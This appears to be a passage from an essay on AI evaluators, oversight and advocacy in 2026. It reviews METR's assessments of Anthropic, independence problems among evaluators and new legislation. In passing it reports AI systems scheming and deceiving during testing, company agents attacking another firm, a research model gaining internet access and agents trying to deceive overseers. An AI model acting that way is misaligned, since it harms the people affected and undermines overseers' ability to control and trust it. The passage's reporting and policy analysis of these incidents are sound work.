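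The October review was harsher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

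Anthropic had the right to veto this review and didn't use it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it judged the company's argument rather than the models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" before the October review, so the review can't be credited with that change.

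METR had more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was technically correct, and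 only somebody with both versions could have noticed how little it revealed. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR on much of the rest.

### Whether testing restrains anybody

An adviser to ControlAI argued in a 2026 essay that evaluations do more harm than good. Apollo published a theory of change in which governments require outside audits and make companies act on bad results. The adviser objected that no such rules exist, and that until they do, evaluators can only inform companies that are free to ignore the findings. The essay also argued that evaluations use up people and money that could have gone into getting the rules passed.

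The adviser's other main objection was about the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how to make it safe. On this view, the companies should have to show that their projects won't kill everyone before they continue. Evaluators instead assume that a company may proceed until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, and they admit that their tests can't establish that a model is safe. Evaluators also say little about extinction, which can reassure people. The adviser searched three evaluators' websites for "extinction" and found two results for METR, one for Apollo and none for the UK's institute.

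Another participant in the discussion made a related point about honesty. An official who hears that today's model can't cause a catastrophe may relax and later wish somebody had pushed harder, even though evaluators often see their work as cooperative because nobody should regret learning a fact.

Defenders replied that the adviser had the order wrong, because lawmakers find it much easier to require a test that companies already undergo than one that nobody knows how to run. One defender compared AI with medicines. US law at first placed few requirements on people who sold drugs. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration more power in stages, and in 1962 it required companies to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it.

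The comparison supports both sides. As the defenders say, the existing agency made the 1962 law practical. But it took public anger over a drug disaster to get the law passed, and only the law put the burden of proof on the companies. Evaluators can prepare for a moment like that, but they can't bring it about.

Defenders also pointed to existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and laws in Texas and South Korea. The adviser was wrong to imply that nothing exists, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on disclosure, which is much less than the theory requires. None of these laws gives an outside evaluator the power to stop a release.

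The adviser also claimed that no external evaluation had ever caused a company to block, postpone or constrain a model before release. No clear case of an outside tester blocking a release is publicly known, but the claim about constraints is too strong. Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic continued training the model and released a later version. FAR.AI's persuasion tests led Google to change Gemini, though that model was already on sale. In each case the company chose to act, so the adviser's narrower claim, that nobody has forced a company to do anything, still seems right.

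At least one company has also weakened its own promises. According to a list by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, the third version of Anthropic's policy tying safeguards to capabilities drops the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the list along with a reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defends the change as necessary for flexibility and says Anthropic has made costly sacrifices for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. The delay shows that a company may hold back a model without a binding promise, but it doesn't help anyone predict when the company will do so.

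Such promises also need tests that can trigger them. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between models, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November paper describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure". METR has responded by assessing companies as well as models. It told donors in June that its first assessment of four companies let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. That is an improvement, but the assessment depended on the companies' cooperation and on METR's judgement about what their agents could do.

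### How independent the evaluators are

Curi reports that METR says it takes no money from the companies that build the most advanced models. METR accepted no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, which is consistent with that statement. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It could hardly have analysed so much material without them, and its staff presumably gained nothing personally.

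A group that refuses fees from AI companies still needs those companies to give it access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) concludes that METR is not, mainly because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't cancel the supervision.

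Gyges also argues, quoting METR's own disclosures, that METR's staff are personally too close to the people they assess. Some have strong social ties to company employees, and METR works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would generally not be allowed to audit it. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

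Defenders usually argue that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are the best qualified to test the companies' models. That is a good reason to hire them, but it doesn't justify letting them assess a former employer the following month.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the evaluators' own rules on employment ties to AI companies. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, requires evaluators to disclose whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company being evaluated, but not whether anyone recently left a job there or is negotiating for one. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

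Bak-Coleman found two examples of these gaps. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks itself, but could still answer "No" to the standard's question about employment. Someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's report on the four companies, including OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't show this person's recent employment there.

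The standard is also weak on evaluators' ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI made Goodfire one of its embedded assessors in 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. The public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to a competing drug maker may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

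These gaps would be easy to close, because most of the remedies involve asking more questions and publishing the answers. A long ban on assessing a former employer would have a bigger downside, since it would exclude many of the people who know how companies train large models. No disclosure rule can solve the problem Bak-Coleman raises, that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

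The system cards that companies publish with their models give a rough idea of how much outsiders contribute. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matches every evaluation in 75 such cards to whoever ran it and whoever funded them. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about two per card from outsiders. The same few outside groups appear repeatedly. Some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate, and their funding is more concentrated in a few donors than chance would produce. The study can only use what companies and funders disclose. It also counts evaluations, so a brief benchmark run and a month of expert testing presumably count the same.

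There is less direct evidence of bias than of evaluators' ties to AI companies. The ControlAI adviser says insiders told him that evaluators who criticise a company in public would lose access to its models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving METR more access. Five days later METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report, and it kept its access. This one favourable case can't show what evaluators decide to leave out. METR's footnote about judgement calls in the OpenAI investigation is better evidence of pressure on evaluators.

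Cotra, one of the OpenAI investigators, has suggested that evaluators publish their evidence as well as their verdicts, so that less depends on their good character. Scientists with no ties to the companies could then check the reasoning and find out which evaluators are too friendly, and rival companies could learn how others handle the same problems. She thinks careful readers of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as she can, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. METR's heavily redacted November assessment falls far short of this standard.

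### What the campaigners can claim

Most Americans now share some of the campaigners' worries. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

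Polls like these don't show who changed people's minds. Public worry rose sharply before most of the campaigns existed. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Yudkowsky's TIME article and the CAIS statement came out in that period, but far more people first used ChatGPT in those months than read either one. MIRI's book came out two years later.

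In late 2025 MIRI said several members of Congress had told its staff the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, and that talks with policymakers had become more productive than a year before. It also thought journalists now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence. But politicians are often polite to people who brief them, and MIRI can't show what the same people would have thought without the book. MIRI itself said it was early to assess the book's impact and unclear how much would turn into action.

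The effect of ControlAI's campaign in Britain is easier to identify because its staff ask each politician to sign a specific statement. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. Few would have signed unprompted. But a politician risks little by signing, and binding rules require a majority.

California and New York passed their laws in 2025, so the incidents of summer 2026 can't have caused them. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored California's SB 53, which gives nonprofits a fair claim to some of the credit. Amodei says that Anthropic also played a key role in SB 53 when supporting it was politically dangerous, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Both may deserve credit, and a bill backed by a leading AI company was presumably easier to sign. The law is a success for the patient, detailed policy work that Muehlhauser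 described, but it contains nothing like the halt that MIRI wants.

The incidents probably mattered more in Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes three major proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. These provisions seem to respond to the attack on Hugging Face, although the idea of working inside companies came from evaluators. Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory risk evaluations in 2025, before the attack. None of the three proposals has become law, and Curi reported in September that people generally did not expect Washington to act soon.

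The marchers in San Francisco in March 2026 wanted leading companies to agree to pause together. Companies did pause or slow some work that year, but separately and for short periods. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, and stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an incident in which a research model got limited access to the internet. Anthropic also reported slowing some training. Cotra gives the incidents and the apparent acceleration of AI progress as the reasons that researchers and industry leaders began to favour slowing down.

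It would still be wrong to credit the incidents alone, because somebody had to explain them. Without METR, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked another company. When Amodei called in September for the industry to pace itself, he described embedded evaluators as the key step for checking whether companies kept their word, and named METR as an example. The nonprofits didn't make the companies want to slow down, but they had spent three years building organisations that could tell whether a company had slowed down.

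### What it cost technical research

The ControlAI adviser thinks evaluations took people and money from campaigning, while theorists usually complain that evaluations and campaigning both took people and money from research. McAleese's counts don't support either complaint strongly, because the new policy and advocacy groups had about twice the staff of METR and Apollo combined, and technical work grew too. The adviser has a stronger case on money, since donors paid for benchmarks far more readily than for lobbying.

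Some researchers changed subjects, but it is less clear that the field lost them. Apollo gave up the interpretability team it had started with, and two of its co-founders went to Goodfire, which studies the same kind of question with far more money. Their work now belongs to a company whose declared purpose includes designing powerful AI, which is a drawback for anyone who worries about speeding up capabilities. Greenblatt went from interpretability to investigating misbehaving agents. Interpretability lost some of his time and gained little in return, but control research gained something that theory and staged experiments had not supplied, a record of how hundreds of real agents tried to deceive their overseers.

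The clearest loss is in agent foundations, which shrank by about half when MIRI parted with its theorists. There is no sign that testing caused this, since MIRI chose to drop the work and nobody has shown that the theorists became evaluators. The importance of the loss can't be judged from headcounts alone. It changes little if such research needs a century, as Soares guessed of some work in 2022, but it is serious if a breakthrough depends on having many people try, which he also believed.
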